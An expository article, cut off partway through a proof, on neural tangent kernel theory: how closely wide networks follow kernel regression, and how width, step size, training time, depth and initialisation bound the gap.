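# When wide neural networks track kernel regression: how width, step size and training time bound the gap

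## Networks, kernels and what it means for one to track the other

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons, and its output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs on a set of examples are close to known target values. Because the output is a nonlinear function of the weights, there is generally no known formula for the result of training. Kernel methods are an older family of learning procedures that predict the value at a new input by combining the known examples according to a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel. Their final predictor can be computed exactly with a matrix inversion.

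Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, gradient descent on the weights makes the output evolve as a kernel method would. This kernel, which they called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its random starting weights. Networks used in practice have finite width, so the remaining question is how far a given network ends up from the kernel predictor, and how that distance depends on the width, the size and number of training steps, and the random starting weights.

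### A two-layer network and its training

Suppose the data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each input xᵢ is a vector of d numbers and each label yᵢ is a single number. A two-layer network predicts the label with the formula

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Here m is the width, the number of neurons in the hidden layer. Neuron r takes the inner product of x with its weight vector wᵣ and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. Common choices are tanh and the ReLU, max(0, z). The output weights aᵣ combine the neurons' outputs. Before training, every coordinate of every wᵣ is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and each aᵣ is set to +1 or −1 at random. Only the wᵣ change during training, which keeps the formulas short. A deeper network stacks several such layers, each with its own factor 1/√m.

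Dividing by √m keeps the initial output at order one whatever the width, because a sum of m terms with random signs has a typical size of √m. Moving a single wᵣ by a unit amount then changes f by only about 1/√m, but a coordinated shift of about 1/√m in each of the m neurons changes f by order one. A wide network can therefore fit its data while each neuron hardly moves, and most of the theory builds on this fact.

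Training minimises the mean squared loss

L = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Each step of gradient descent subtracts η∇L from the weights θ, where η is the step size (also called the learning rate). When η is very small, gradient descent approximates gradient flow, in which the weights change continuously according to dθ/dt = −∇L. T steps then correspond to running the flow for time t = ηT. Most bounds on the gap between networks and kernels depend on η and T mainly through this product, the effective training time.

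Papers differ on whether the squared loss includes the factor 1/n. Many use the plain sum of squares, whose gradient is n times larger than that of the average. A step size of η on the sum therefore has the same effect as a step size of nη on the average, and a training time of t on the sum corresponds to nt on the average.

### Kernels and kernel least squares

A kernel K(x, x′) is a symmetric function of two inputs whose matrix of values on any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. It can always be written as an inner product between feature vectors of x and x′. Every kernel has a function space, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains all weighted sums Σᵢ cᵢK(zᵢ, ·) of kernel functions centred at arbitrary points zᵢ, together with their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(zᵢ, zⱼ), and functions that are rough relative to the kernel have a large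 norm.

Kernel gradient descent works on the squared loss directly in this space, with no weights in between. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, write the update, starting from g₀ = 0, as

gₖ₊₁ = gₖ − (η/n) Σᵢ (gₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K(xᵢ, ·).

Each step adds a copy of the kernel centred at each training input, scaled by the current error there and with the opposite sign. Let G be the n-by-n matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ), let k(x) be the vector with entries K(x, xᵢ), and let y be the vector of labels. On the training inputs, one step multiplies the vector of errors by I − ηG/n, where I is the identity matrix. After T steps the predictor is

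g_T(x) = k(x)·G⁻¹(I − (I − ηG/n)^T) y.

If G is invertible and the step size is small enough, the power goes to zero as T grows, leaving k(x)·G⁻¹y. This is kernel least squares without a penalty. It fits every training label exactly and has the smallest norm of all functions in the space that do so.

Kernel ridge regression adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖g‖² to the loss, which changes the solution to k(x)·(G + nλI)⁻¹y. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the unpenalised one. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a penalty. Along an eigenvector of G/n with eigenvalue s, ridge regression fits a fraction s/(s + λ) of the labels' component, and T steps of gradient descent fit a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)^T. Both methods leave directions mostly unfitted when s is well below a threshold, which is about λ for the penalty and about 1/(ηT) for early stopping.

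The formula also shows why the product ηT is the natural measure of effective training time. For s = 0.01 and ηT = 100, a thousand steps of size 0.1 leave a fraction 0.368 of the error, and a hundred steps of size 1 leave 0.366.

### The kernel inside gradient descent

Back to the network, under gradient flow. The gradient of the loss is a sum over the training examples, so the weights move according to

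dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, that is,

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ Kₜ(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), with Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Kₜ is the neural tangent kernel at time t. It measures how much a change of the weights that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x. Write u(t) for the vector of outputs on the n training inputs and H(t) for the matrix with entries Kₜ(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n. Then

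du/dt = −H(t)(u − y).

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, prove this as a short lemma for the plain-sum loss, where the factor 1/n drops out of H. The derivation holds for any model whose output is differentiable in its parameters, regardless of width or architecture. The only difficulty is that H(t) changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights and the weights move.

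Suppose, though, that the kernel stayed constant. The equation would then be linear with constant coefficients, and the error on the training inputs would shrink as e^(−Ht). Integrating the equation for a new input x, from an initial output of zero, gives

f(x) = k(x)·G⁻¹(I − e^(−Gt/n)) y.

This is the kernel gradient descent formula with an exponential in place of the T-th power. A network with a constant tangent kernel performs kernel regression, and its prediction at the end of training is k(x)·G⁻¹y.

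For the two-layer network the kernel is easy to write out:

Kₜ(x, x′) = (x·x′) · (1/m) Σᵣ σ′(wᵣ·x) σ′(wᵣ·x′).

The signs aᵣ drop out because they are squared. (If the output weights are trained too, the kernel gains a second term, the average of σ(wᵣ·x)σ(wᵣ·x′).) At the start of training the wᵣ are independent random draws, so for large m the kernel is close to its expected value, the limiting kernel K. With the ReLU, σ′ is 1 when wᵣ·x is positive and 0 otherwise. The expected value of σ′(wᵣ·x)σ′(wᵣ·x′) is then the probability that a random direction has a positive inner product with both inputs, which is (π − φ)/(2π) when the angle between them is φ. For inputs of length one, x·x′ = cos φ, so K(x, x′) = cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π).

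For example, two training inputs 60 degrees apart give a matrix G with 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2/3 in the direction of equal labels and 1/3 in the direction of opposite labels. Dividing these by n = 2 gives the decay rates, so the error decays as e^(−t/3) when the labels are equal and as e^(−t/6) when they are opposite. Opposite labels therefore take twice as long to fit. If both labels are 1, the final prediction halfway between the two inputs is about 1.08.

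The smallest eigenvalue of G, 1/3 in this example, is called λ0. Because G is not divided by n, the slowest component of the error decays at the rate λ0/n under the averaged loss. λ0 is zero if two inputs are identical and tiny if they are nearly identical. Jacot and colleagues, whose networks also have bias terms and train all their weights, proved that λ0 is positive when the training inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere and σ is not a polynomial. It can still be small. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, estimated values between 0.048 and 0.066 for tanh networks with 16 random inputs on the sphere in 8 dimensions.

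A random network does not start at zero. In the wide limit, its initial output f₀ is a random Gaussian function. Jacot and colleagues showed that under a constant kernel the final prediction is k(x)·G⁻¹y plus a leftover term, f₀(x) − k(x)·G⁻¹u(0), which is zero on the training inputs but generally not elsewhere. Arora and colleagues shrink this term by multiplying the whole output by a small constant. A more common method is symmetric initialisation, in which neurons start in identical pairs with opposite output signs, so that the initial network outputs exactly zero everywhere. This has a modest drawback in a two-layer network because, as Zhu notes, the initial kernel is then an average over m/2 independent neurons instead of m. In the deep networks of Zhou and colleagues, which pair the neurons of the last hidden layer, the cancellation also removes the gradients of every earlier layer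 at the start. The initial kernel therefore comes from the last hidden layer alone and differs from that of an unpaired deep network.

### Four predictors

Proofs that a network tracks a kernel method compare four functions, all built from the same data, step size and number of steps:

- The trained network, which is what T steps of gradient descent on the weights produce.
- The linearised network, the first-order Taylor expansion f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ(T) − θ(0)) in the weights around their starting values. It is linear in the weights and still nonlinear in the input x.
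- Kernel gradient descent with the initial kernel K^m, the tangent kernel of this particular random draw of m neurons before any training.
- Kernel gradient descent with the limiting kernel K, which no longer depends on the random draw.

The literature contains two versions of the linearised network. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, run gradient descent on the expansion itself. This makes it an ordinary linear model with ∇f₀(x) as its features, and when the initial output is zero its predictions match kernel gradient descent on K^m exactly. Zhou and colleagues instead evaluate the expansion at the weights that the real network reached. Their version is a little closer to the trained network and needs its own comparison with the kernel predictor.

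The gaps between these functions have different causes. The trained network differs from its linearisation because f curves as the weights move. The linearisation at the real weights differs from kernel gradient descent on K^m because those weights were updated using gradients at moving weights and the slightly different errors of the real network. Kernel gradient descent on K^m differs from kernel gradient descent on K because m neurons are a finite sample. The distance from the trained network to kernel gradient descent on K is at most the sum of these three gaps, and Zhou and colleagues organise their proof around this bound.

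### Coupling bounds and the distances they use

A coupling bound is an upper limit on the distance between the trained network and a kernel predictor trained on the same data with the same step size and number of steps. In a typical bound, if m exceeds some threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialisation, the distance is at most a quantity that falls as m grows and may rise with ηT. The bound's usefulness depends heavily on how distance is measured.

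The weakest choice is to compare the two predictors only at the n training inputs, where a theorem about optimisation is enough to show that they agree late in training. Zhu proved, in a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean, that a sufficiently wide two-layer network with λ0 > 0 keeps its squared training error below ‖y‖²e^(−λ0t/2n), after conversion to the averaged loss. Kernel gradient descent also drives its training error to zero, so both predictors approach the labels. But two functions can agree on every training input and differ on all other inputs, which are the ones a user of the network cares about.

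Arora and colleagues bound the gap at one test input, chosen before the weights are drawn at random. The bound has a small probability of failing at each input separately. They note that adding up these probabilities extends the guarantee to a finite set of test inputs, even an exponentially large one. Lee and colleagues also work input by input. Their bound on the gap to the linearised network is of order 1/√m and covers all training times at once.

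Zhou and colleagues average the squared gap over the data distribution. This distance is convenient for least squares because a predictor's excess risk (its expected loss on new data beyond the unavoidable minimum) equals half its averaged squared distance from the best possible predictor. So if the kernel predictor has low risk and the averaged gap is small, the network also has low risk.

A uniform bound limits the largest gap over all inputs in a region. It is the strongest kind of bound comparing one network with one kernel predictor, and it implies both the averaged and the single-input versions. Zhou and colleagues obtain their averaged bound partly this way, controlling the linearisation error and the difference between K^m and K uniformly before they average. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for wide ReLU networks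 with mirrored initialisation (another name for the paired start), the tangent kernel stays close to the limiting kernel uniformly over a bounded set of inputs and throughout training. This result leads to an approximation of the network's predictor.

Another approach compares probability distributions instead of individual networks. Training many networks from independent random starts yields a spread of predictions at each input, and the infinite-width theory predicts that this spread is Gaussian. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are by pairing draws from one with draws from the other as closely as possible. The quadratic version is the root-mean-square difference under the best pairing. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, showed that for a two-layer network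 of width m, the squared quadratic distance at a test input is at most of order (log m)/m at any positive training time. The bound also holds over training times that grow polynomially with the width. For quantum neural networks, *Quantitative convergence of trained quantum neural networks to a Gaussian process* (2024) gives a bound in the Wasserstein distance of order 1 that holds uniformly in time.

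A distributional bound is suitable when the network starts from a random output and the question concerns an ensemble, such as how much predictions vary between training runs. It is less useful for studying a single trained network. If each network can be paired with a kernel predictor that is close to it in mean square, the Wasserstein distance is also small, but a small Wasserstein distance does not identify which kernel predictor is paired with a given network.

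### From a limit theorem to finite widths

The 2018 result came in two parts. Jacot and colleagues took fully connected networks of any fixed depth, with standard normal starting weights and the 1/√width scaling in every layer. Their first theorem concerns the start of training. As the widths go to infinity, the random tangent kernel converges in probability to a deterministic kernel, which a recursion over the layers computes:

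K⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = K⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′) · Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) + Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′).

Here Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ is the expected value of σ(u)σ(v), where u and v are jointly Gaussian inputs to the neurons of that layer, plus a constant from the biases. Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ is the expected value of σ′(u)σ′(v), where σ′ is the derivative of σ. The last summand comes from training the last layer, and the product term comes from the layers below.

The second theorem covers training. If the activation is smooth enough to have a bounded second derivative, and the accumulated training signal over a fixed time interval [0, T] stays bounded, then the kernel stays at its initial limit K uniformly over that interval. With squared loss, the accumulated signal stays bounded because the training error only decreases. In the limit, the network therefore follows kernel gradient descent with K, even though the loss is not convex in the weights. The change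 in each hidden activation vanishes as the width grows, but the lower layers still contribute to learning because many tiny changes add up.

However, the theorem gives no rate, so it cannot be used to bound the gap for a network of width 1,000 or to find the width at which the kernel comes within, say, one percent of its limit. It takes the widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting with the first, which no actual network does. Some rates appear inside the proof, where the weights and activations of the last hidden layer change by order 1/√m, but only after every earlier layer has become infinitely wide. The time interval is fixed while the width grows, so the theorem does not cover training to convergence. On a finite dataset, convergence of the kernel means convergence at pairs of data points.

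The next year, Arora and colleagues, who called the earlier proof "slightly heuristic", gave the first non-asymptotic version. They bounded the gap between a fully trained ReLU network and kernel regression at a fixed test input. The bound holds when every layer has the same finite width and that width is above a threshold polynomial in n, the depth, 1/λ0 and other quantities.

The strength of a finite-width guarantee of this sort depends on seven quantities. The gap shrinks with the width m. The step size η and the number of steps T matter mainly through their product ηT, though a large η also makes gradient descent stop resembling gradient flow. A larger sample size n slows the fitting, through the rate λ0/n, and adds inputs on which the kernel must stay nearly constant. The constants grow with depth, and in the bounds of Zhou and colleagues they grow exponentially. The movement radius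 R, the largest distance of the weights from their initial values during training, limits how much the tangent kernel can change. Proofs differ in whether they rely on the smallest eigenvalue λ0. Those that do can cover unlimited training time but may require an enormous width when λ0 is small, while Zhou and colleagues do without it and accept a bound that grows with ηT.

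## How random initialisation approximates the limiting kernel

Even before training, the initial kernel K^m differs from the limiting kernel K. In a two-layer network, the difference is a sampling error of order 1/√m. In deeper networks, each random layer feeds the next, and the proofs give slower rates, constants that grow with depth, or both.

### The initial kernel as an average over neurons

For a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output signs and inputs of length one, the two kernels are

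K^m(x, x′) = (x·x′) · (1/m) Σᵣ 1[wᵣ·x > 0] 1[wᵣ·x′ > 0],

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) · (π − φ)/(2π),

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and φ is the angle between the inputs. K^m contains the fraction of the m neurons that are active on both inputs, and K contains the probability that a random neuron is. The two are related like the share of heads in m coin tosses and the probability of heads.

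This makes K^m a random-feature approximation, which replaces an exact kernel with the inner product of finitely many randomly generated features. Neuron r contributes the d features aᵣσ′(wᵣ·x)x/√m. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) applies the law of large numbers to such averages and proves that the kernel of a two-layer network converges with probability one if σ and σ′ grow at most linearly. The convergence rate follows from the variance of a single neuron's contribution.

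For the earlier pair of inputs 60 degrees apart, K(x, x′) = 1/6. Suppose that, of eight randomly drawn neurons, three are active on both inputs, one only on the first, two only on the second and two on neither. The initial kernel matrix then has off-diagonal entries of (1/2)(3/8) = 0.1875 and diagonal entries of 0.5 and 0.625. Its eigenvalues are 0.760 and 0.365, compared with 0.667 and 0.333 for the limiting kernel.

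Each neuron contributes 1/2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, so the standard deviation is 0.236 per neuron and 0.236/√m for the average over m neurons. The standard deviation of the average is 14 percent of the limiting value 1/6 at width 100 and 1.4 percent at width 10,000. Reducing it to one percent takes 20,000 neurons, or 40,000 with symmetric initialisation, which halves the number of independent neurons.

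The slow rate matters in practice. Arora and colleagues found that kernels built from the random gradients of convolutional networks of practical size did much worse on the CIFAR-10 image dataset than the exact limiting kernel. Even on the easier task of distinguishing airplanes from cars, the approximation could lower accuracy by 5 percent.

### From one pair of inputs to all of them

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound for averages of independent bounded terms, turns the sampling error into a guarantee. For the ReLU network above and one fixed pair of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

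|K^m(x, x′) − K(x, x′)| ≤ √(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

An error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 neurons by this bound.

A training set of n inputs has n² pairs. If the bound fails for each pair with probability at most δ/n², it holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and log(2/δ) becomes log(2n²/δ). For a thousand inputs, keeping the error of all million entries within 0.01 takes a width of about 87,500, less than five times the width needed for one pair. A symmetric n-by-n matrix with entries of size at most ε has no eigenvalue larger than nε in absolute value. The matrix G/n, which sets the speed of training under the averaged loss, therefore differs from its limit by at most ε in operator norm (the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference). This error bound falls as 1/√m and depends only logarithmically on n.

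Deep networks are more complicated because the inputs to each hidden layer after the first are themselves random, so errors in one layer pass to the next. The same weights also carry signals forward and gradients backward, which correlates factors that are independent only in the infinite-width calculation.

For a fixed pair of inputs of length at most one, Arora and colleagues proved that the kernel of a ReLU network with L hidden layers is within (L + 1)ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every hidden width exceeds a constant times (L⁶/ε⁴)·log(L/δ). The error is therefore at most about L^(5/2)·m^(−1/4), where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Under this bound, halving the error takes sixteen times the width, compared with four times for a two-layer network, and a total error of e at depth L takes a width of order L¹⁰/e⁴. But the theorem allows hidden layers of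 different widths, as long as the narrowest is wide enough.

A fourth root can arise because the ReLU has a kink. In a deep ReLU network, one factor of the kernel is (π − φ)/π, where φ here is the angle between the two inputs as the layer below represents them. The random weights perturb the correlation ρ = cos φ, and near ρ = 1 the angle is about √(2(1 − ρ)). If the correlation is 0.99 instead of 1, the angle is 0.14 radians instead of 0, and the factor drops from 1 to 0.955. An error of s in the correlation can therefore cause an error of order √s in the factor, so a sampling error of 1/√m can become an error of order m^(−1/4). If σ has a bounded second derivative, the factor changes only in proportion to s.

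The loss is avoidable for activations with a kink, at least on a finite dataset. Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, studied activations of the form as + b|s|, which include the ReLU. They tracked the norms of the layer outputs and the cosine distances between them instead of the inner products, which gives a sharper error bound for the angles. They also proved that the correlation between forward and backward signals adds an error of only order 1/m. Their bound on the error of the whole matrix G/n is of order m^(−1/2) up to logarithms, and its constant grows only slightly faster than linearly with depth. The bound requires an unusual architecture in which the k-th hidden layer has k²m neurons. The constants are smaller for the absolute value than for the ReLU.

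A uniform bound must cover infinitely many inputs, so summing failure probabilities over pairs of inputs is not enough. Zhou and colleagues use a grid on the unit sphere. With spacing 1/m, the grid has at most (3m)^d points. Failure probabilities enter the bound through a logarithm, so covering the whole grid adds only a factor of about d·log m under the square root. The proof establishes concentration at every pair of grid points and extends it to the inputs in between by continuity. The continuity step requires a bounded σ″ because the backward signal contains σ′ at every neuron. The ReLU does not meet this condition, since an arbitrarily small change of input can switch some neuron on or off.

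For ReLU networks, Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Overparametrized Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, instead counted activation patterns, the lists of which neurons are on. A network with mL neurons could have 2^(mL) patterns, but they showed that the number is only polynomial in m. The resulting uniform error, as Zhou and colleagues state it, is of order C^L·m^(−1/6) + √(dL·log m/m), for widths above order d²·e^(L²). With four layers, the factor e^(L²) alone is about nine million.

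For smooth activations, Zhou and colleagues improved the bound on the uniform error to C^L·√(d·log²m/m). Reducing the kernel error tenfold takes about a hundred times the width at a rate of m^(−1/2), and a million times at m^(−1/6). Their bound depends neither on n nor on the smallest eigenvalue λ0. However, it also requires σ itself to be bounded, which holds for tanh and the sigmoid but not for the GeLU, a smoothed ReLU common in language models. The factor C^L also remains, so the theorem is informative mainly for shallow networks.

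| Network | Where the bound holds | Error, up to logarithms | Growth with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU | one pair of inputs | m^(−1/2) | none |
| Deep ReLU (Arora and colleagues) | one pair of inputs | m^(−1/4) | L^(5/2) |
| Deep ReLU, k-th layer of width k²m (Terjék and González-Sánchez) | the matrix G/n | m^(−1/2) | about L·log L |
| Deep ReLU (Xu and Zhu) | all inputs on the sphere | m^(−1/6) | exponential |
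| Deep, bounded and smooth σ (Zhou and colleagues) | all inputs on the sphere | m^(−1/2) | exponential |

Uniform rates matter most for predictions at new inputs, where the kernel error enters multiplied by a power of the effective training time.

### What symmetric initialisation removes

Symmetric initialisation removes the random initial output f₀, which in a wide two-layer ReLU network with random signs has variance 1/2 at inputs of length one. From an ordinary start, the prediction at time t under a constant kernel is the prediction from a zero start plus

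f₀(x) − k(x)·G⁻¹(I − e^(−Gt/n)) u(0),

where u(0) again holds the initial outputs on the training inputs. As t grows, this becomes the leftover term that Jacot and colleagues derived.

The variation left by random initialisation depends on the distance from the data. When the two training inputs are 60 degrees apart, the standard deviation after training to convergence is 0.13 halfway between them, where the prediction is 1.08 if both labels are 1. At the opposite point of the sphere, the standard deviation is 0.72, slightly more than that of the untrained network f₀.

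*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) studies how random initialisation affects learning. It proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with standard random initialisation stays close to kernel gradient flow started from a random Gaussian function, uniformly over inputs and training times. The proof does not give the rate at which the gap shrinks with width. The paper also measures the smoothness of the random function on a scale s, where s = 0 contains all square-integrable functions and s = 1 is the kernel's own function space. For inputs of dimension d, the random function belongs, with probability one, to the spaces with s < 3/(d+1) and to no others. It therefore lies outside the kernel's function space when d is two or more, and it gets rougher as d grows.

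When a network starts from a random function, its squared error after training on n samples falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target and however well the stopping time is chosen. In ten dimensions, halving the error then takes about twenty times more data. If the network instead starts from the zero function and the target lies in the kernel's function space, the rate in ten dimensions is n^(−11/21), and halving the error takes just under four times more data. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer symmetric initialisation. They also see a possible weakness in the kernel theory, since ordinary networks start from a random function and still generalise well.

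There are two ways to make a deep network output zero at initialisation, and they lead to different kernels. Chen and colleagues describe full mirroring, which uses two copies f₁ and f₂ of a network with identical starting weights and outputs (f₁ − f₂)/√2. The tangent kernel of the pair is the average of two equal kernels, so it equals the kernel of one copy, and every layer still contributes. Full mirroring doubles the number of weights.

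Zhou and colleagues pair only the neurons in the last hidden layer, which removes the tangent features of the lower layers. A change in a lower layer affects both neurons in a pair equally, and their opposite output weights cancel the two effects. Changing the incoming weights of only one neuron has an effect that does not cancel, so the last hidden layer keeps its tangent features. The remaining kernel is the correlation of the signals entering the last hidden layer times the expected product of that layer's derivatives.

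The effect of pairing is easy to compute for the ReLU, although the theorem of Zhou and colleagues does not cover that activation. With two hidden layers, the usual normalisation, fixed output weights and inputs 60 degrees apart, an unpaired network has a limiting kernel matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 0.668 off it. Pairing changes these entries to 1 and 0.431. The smallest eigenvalue falls from 1.33 to 0.57, so the slowest direction takes 2.3 times as long to fit at the same step size. The relative similarity of the two inputs also rises from 0.33 to 0.43, which changing the step size cannot undo. The pairs separate at the first step, after which the lower layers receive small gradients, but the limiting kernel in the theorem is the last-layer kernel.

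### Depth relative to width

The limit theorems fix the depth while the width grows, but Hanin and Nica (2019) let both vary in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*. For fully connected ReLU networks of depth L and width m, with all weights and biases trainable, they calculated the first two moments of K^m(x, x). The mean is exactly L(1/2 + |x|²/d) at every width, but the spread is not constant. The second moment divided by the squared mean lies between two constant multiples of e^(5L/m).

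The exponential arises because the kernel is a sum of products with a random factor from each layer. Each factor fluctuates with a relative variance of order 1/m, and L such fluctuations compound. The exponential is 1.05 for ten layers of width 1,000 and 148 for a hundred layers of width 100. Hanin and Nica do not specify the constants, so their result does not determine the spread of a shallow, wide network. It shows that the kernel stays random if depth and width grow in proportion, however large both become. Hanin and Nica also found that one gradient step on x changes K^m(x, x) by an average of order (L²/(md))·e^(5L/m), relative to its mean and per unit of step size. The kernel in such networks therefore also changes during training.

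For layers of unequal width, the sum of the reciprocals of the widths replaces L/m. Terjék and González-Sánchez give the k-th layer k²m neurons, which keeps this sum below 1.65/m at any depth.

In a deep network, finite width also shifts the mean of the kernel. The mean of K^m(x, x′) over initialisations is K(x, x′) plus a correction of order 1/m. A two-layer network with fixed output signs has no such shift, because its kernel is an average of identically distributed terms and so has the same mean as one term. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, compute the correction with these diagrams, a tool from particle physics. Each diagram is a small graph that stands for one term of the expansion in 1/m, and fixed rules convert it into a formula. Five diagrams give the correction to the mean in one layer from quantities in the layer below,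 so a computer can calculate the correction layer by layer.

They checked the result on fully connected GeLU networks. For an off-diagonal entry at the fourth layer, the corrected kernel closely matched the average over 100,000 randomly initialised networks at widths above about 20. For ReLU and other scale-invariant activations, they proved that the mean of the diagonal entries has no correction at any order, in line with Hanin and Nica's exact formula. The off-diagonal entries do have a correction.

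This accuracy applies to the average over many networks. At width 100, the mean shifts by a relative amount of order 1/100, while a single network typically deviates from the mean by a relative amount of order 1/10. The corrections therefore improve predictions about an ensemble much more than those about one trained network.

Guillen and colleagues also proved that the initialisation variance that keeps signals from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth at infinite width does the same for the kernel's statistics, at every order in 1/m. This result is compatible with an exponential in L/m, because each term in the expansion of e^(5L/m) in powers of 1/m grows only polynomially in L.

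### The smallest eigenvalue at initialisation

Many convergence proofs need the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix to be well above zero. If training changes only the hidden weights of a two-layer network, the matrix has rank at most md, so a positive smallest eigenvalue requires md to be at least n.

The most common sufficient condition is that the initial matrix G^m is close to its limit G. If the two differ by at most λ0/4 in operator norm, the smallest eigenvalue of G^m is at least 3λ0/4. An error of at most λ0/(4n) in each entry ensures this, and by Hoeffding's inequality a width of 8n²·log(2n²/δ)/λ0² is enough. Zhou and colleagues report that Du and colleagues obtained the same n²/λ0² scaling for the last-hidden-layer kernel of deep networks with smooth activations.

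This argument requires more width than necessary because it controls every direction to an accuracy needed only in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. G^m is the average of m independent matrices, one per neuron. None has a negative eigenvalue, and for inputs of length one and |σ′| ≤ 1, none has an eigenvalue above n. A matrix Chernoff inequality, which extends the usual tail bounds to matrices, then implies that the smallest eigenvalue of G^m is above 3λ0/4 with probability at least 1 − δ once m exceeds 32(n/λ0)·log(n/δ). Apart from the logarithm, the required width now grows as n/λ0 instead of its square.

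The difference is large even for small datasets. Suppose 16 unit-length inputs in 8 dimensions have λ0 = 0.05. For 95 percent confidence, the entrywise argument gives a sufficient width of 7.6 million and the Chernoff argument about 59,000, while the rank condition only requires a width of at least 2. The width actually needed is probably far below both sufficient widths. For the two ReLU inputs 60 degrees apart, where λ0 = 1/3, a normal approximation suggests that about 30 neurons are enough, compared with 710 from the Chernoff bound and 1,460 from the entrywise one. Terjék and González-Sánchez list papers that study the smallest eigenvalue at initialisation directly, including work by Montanari and Zhong and by Bombari and colleagues.

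Changing the distribution of the starting weights can also reduce the width. Under the normal distribution, the neurons that matter for the weakest directions of G may be rare, and the factor 1/λ0 in the Chernoff width accounts for this. Leverage-score sampling, a technique from randomised linear algebra, draws such neurons more often. Let M(w) be the n-by-n matrix that a neuron with weights w contributes to the kernel, and define its leverage score as the trace of G⁻¹M(w). The score is large when the neuron contributes in directions where G is weak, and its average under the normal distribution is n.

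The method draws each wᵣ from the normal density multiplied by its leverage score and divided by n. It then multiplies the neuron's output weight by √(n/score), which cancels the change of density and keeps the expected kernel equal to K. Each neuron's matrix now contributes the same total amount, n, when measured relative to G. The Chernoff argument then gives a width of 32n·log(n/δ), which no longer depends on λ0. In the example with 16 inputs, the width falls from 59,000 to about 3,000. If the method adds a ridge penalty to G, an effective dimension that can be much smaller than n replaces n.

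The scores depend on the training inputs and on the inverse of G, so one must compute the limiting kernel matrix before drawing the network. The guarantee also covers only the training inputs. At other inputs, the rescaled neurons still give the right kernel on average, but a neuron with a very small score has a very large output weight, so the kernel can fluctuate more than under the normal draw.

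## Why the weights move little and the network stays nearly linear

The initial kernel K^m describes a network only before its first training step. How much the tangent kernel changes afterwards depends on the movement radius R and on the curvature of the output, measured by the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f(x) with respect to all the weights. If that norm is at most H within distance R of the starting weights, then by Taylor's theorem the network differs from its linearisation by at most HR²/2, and its gradient differs from the initial gradient by at most HR.

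### A complete proof for two layers

Take the two-layer network with fixed output signs, inputs of length one, labels in [−1, 1] and symmetric initialisation. Suppose |σ′| is at most A and |σ″| is at most B everywhere, and write θ for the vector of all hidden weights. The initial output is zero, so the initial loss is (1/2n)Σᵢyᵢ², which is at most 1/2. Let β = A² + 2B/√m and let the step size be at most 1/β. Then the loss never rises, and after k steps, at every input x of length one,

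- |θ(k) − θ(0)|² ≤ ηk,
- |f(x) − f_lin(x)| ≤ Bηk/(2√m),
- |∇f(x) − ∇f₀(x)| ≤ B√(ηk/m).

Here f_lin is the linearised network at the weights that the real network reached.

Each neuron's weights appear in only one term of the output, so the Hessian of f(x) in the weights is block-diagonal, with one d-by-d block per neuron. The block for neuron r is (aᵣ/√m)σ″(wᵣ·x)xxᵀ, which has norm at most B/√m. The norm of a block-diagonal matrix is the largest norm among its blocks, so the whole Hessian also has norm at most B/√m, whatever the weights are.

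The loss has its own Hessian,

∇²L = (1/n) Σᵢ [∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f(xᵢ)].

The part with the products of gradients has norm at most A². The rest has norm at most B/√m times the mean absolute error on the training inputs, and that error is at most √(2L).

At this point the argument could become circular. A step reliably lowers the loss only if its curvature is bounded along the step. That curvature depends on the errors, which stay bounded only if the loss has not risen.

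Induction over the steps removes the problem. Suppose the loss after k steps is at most 1/2. The mean absolute error is then at most 1, and the gradient of the loss has length at most A. During the next step, each output changes by at most ηA², which is at most 1 for the allowed step sizes. The mean absolute error therefore stays below 2 along the whole step, and the curvature of the loss stays below β. Taylor's theorem now gives the descent inequality

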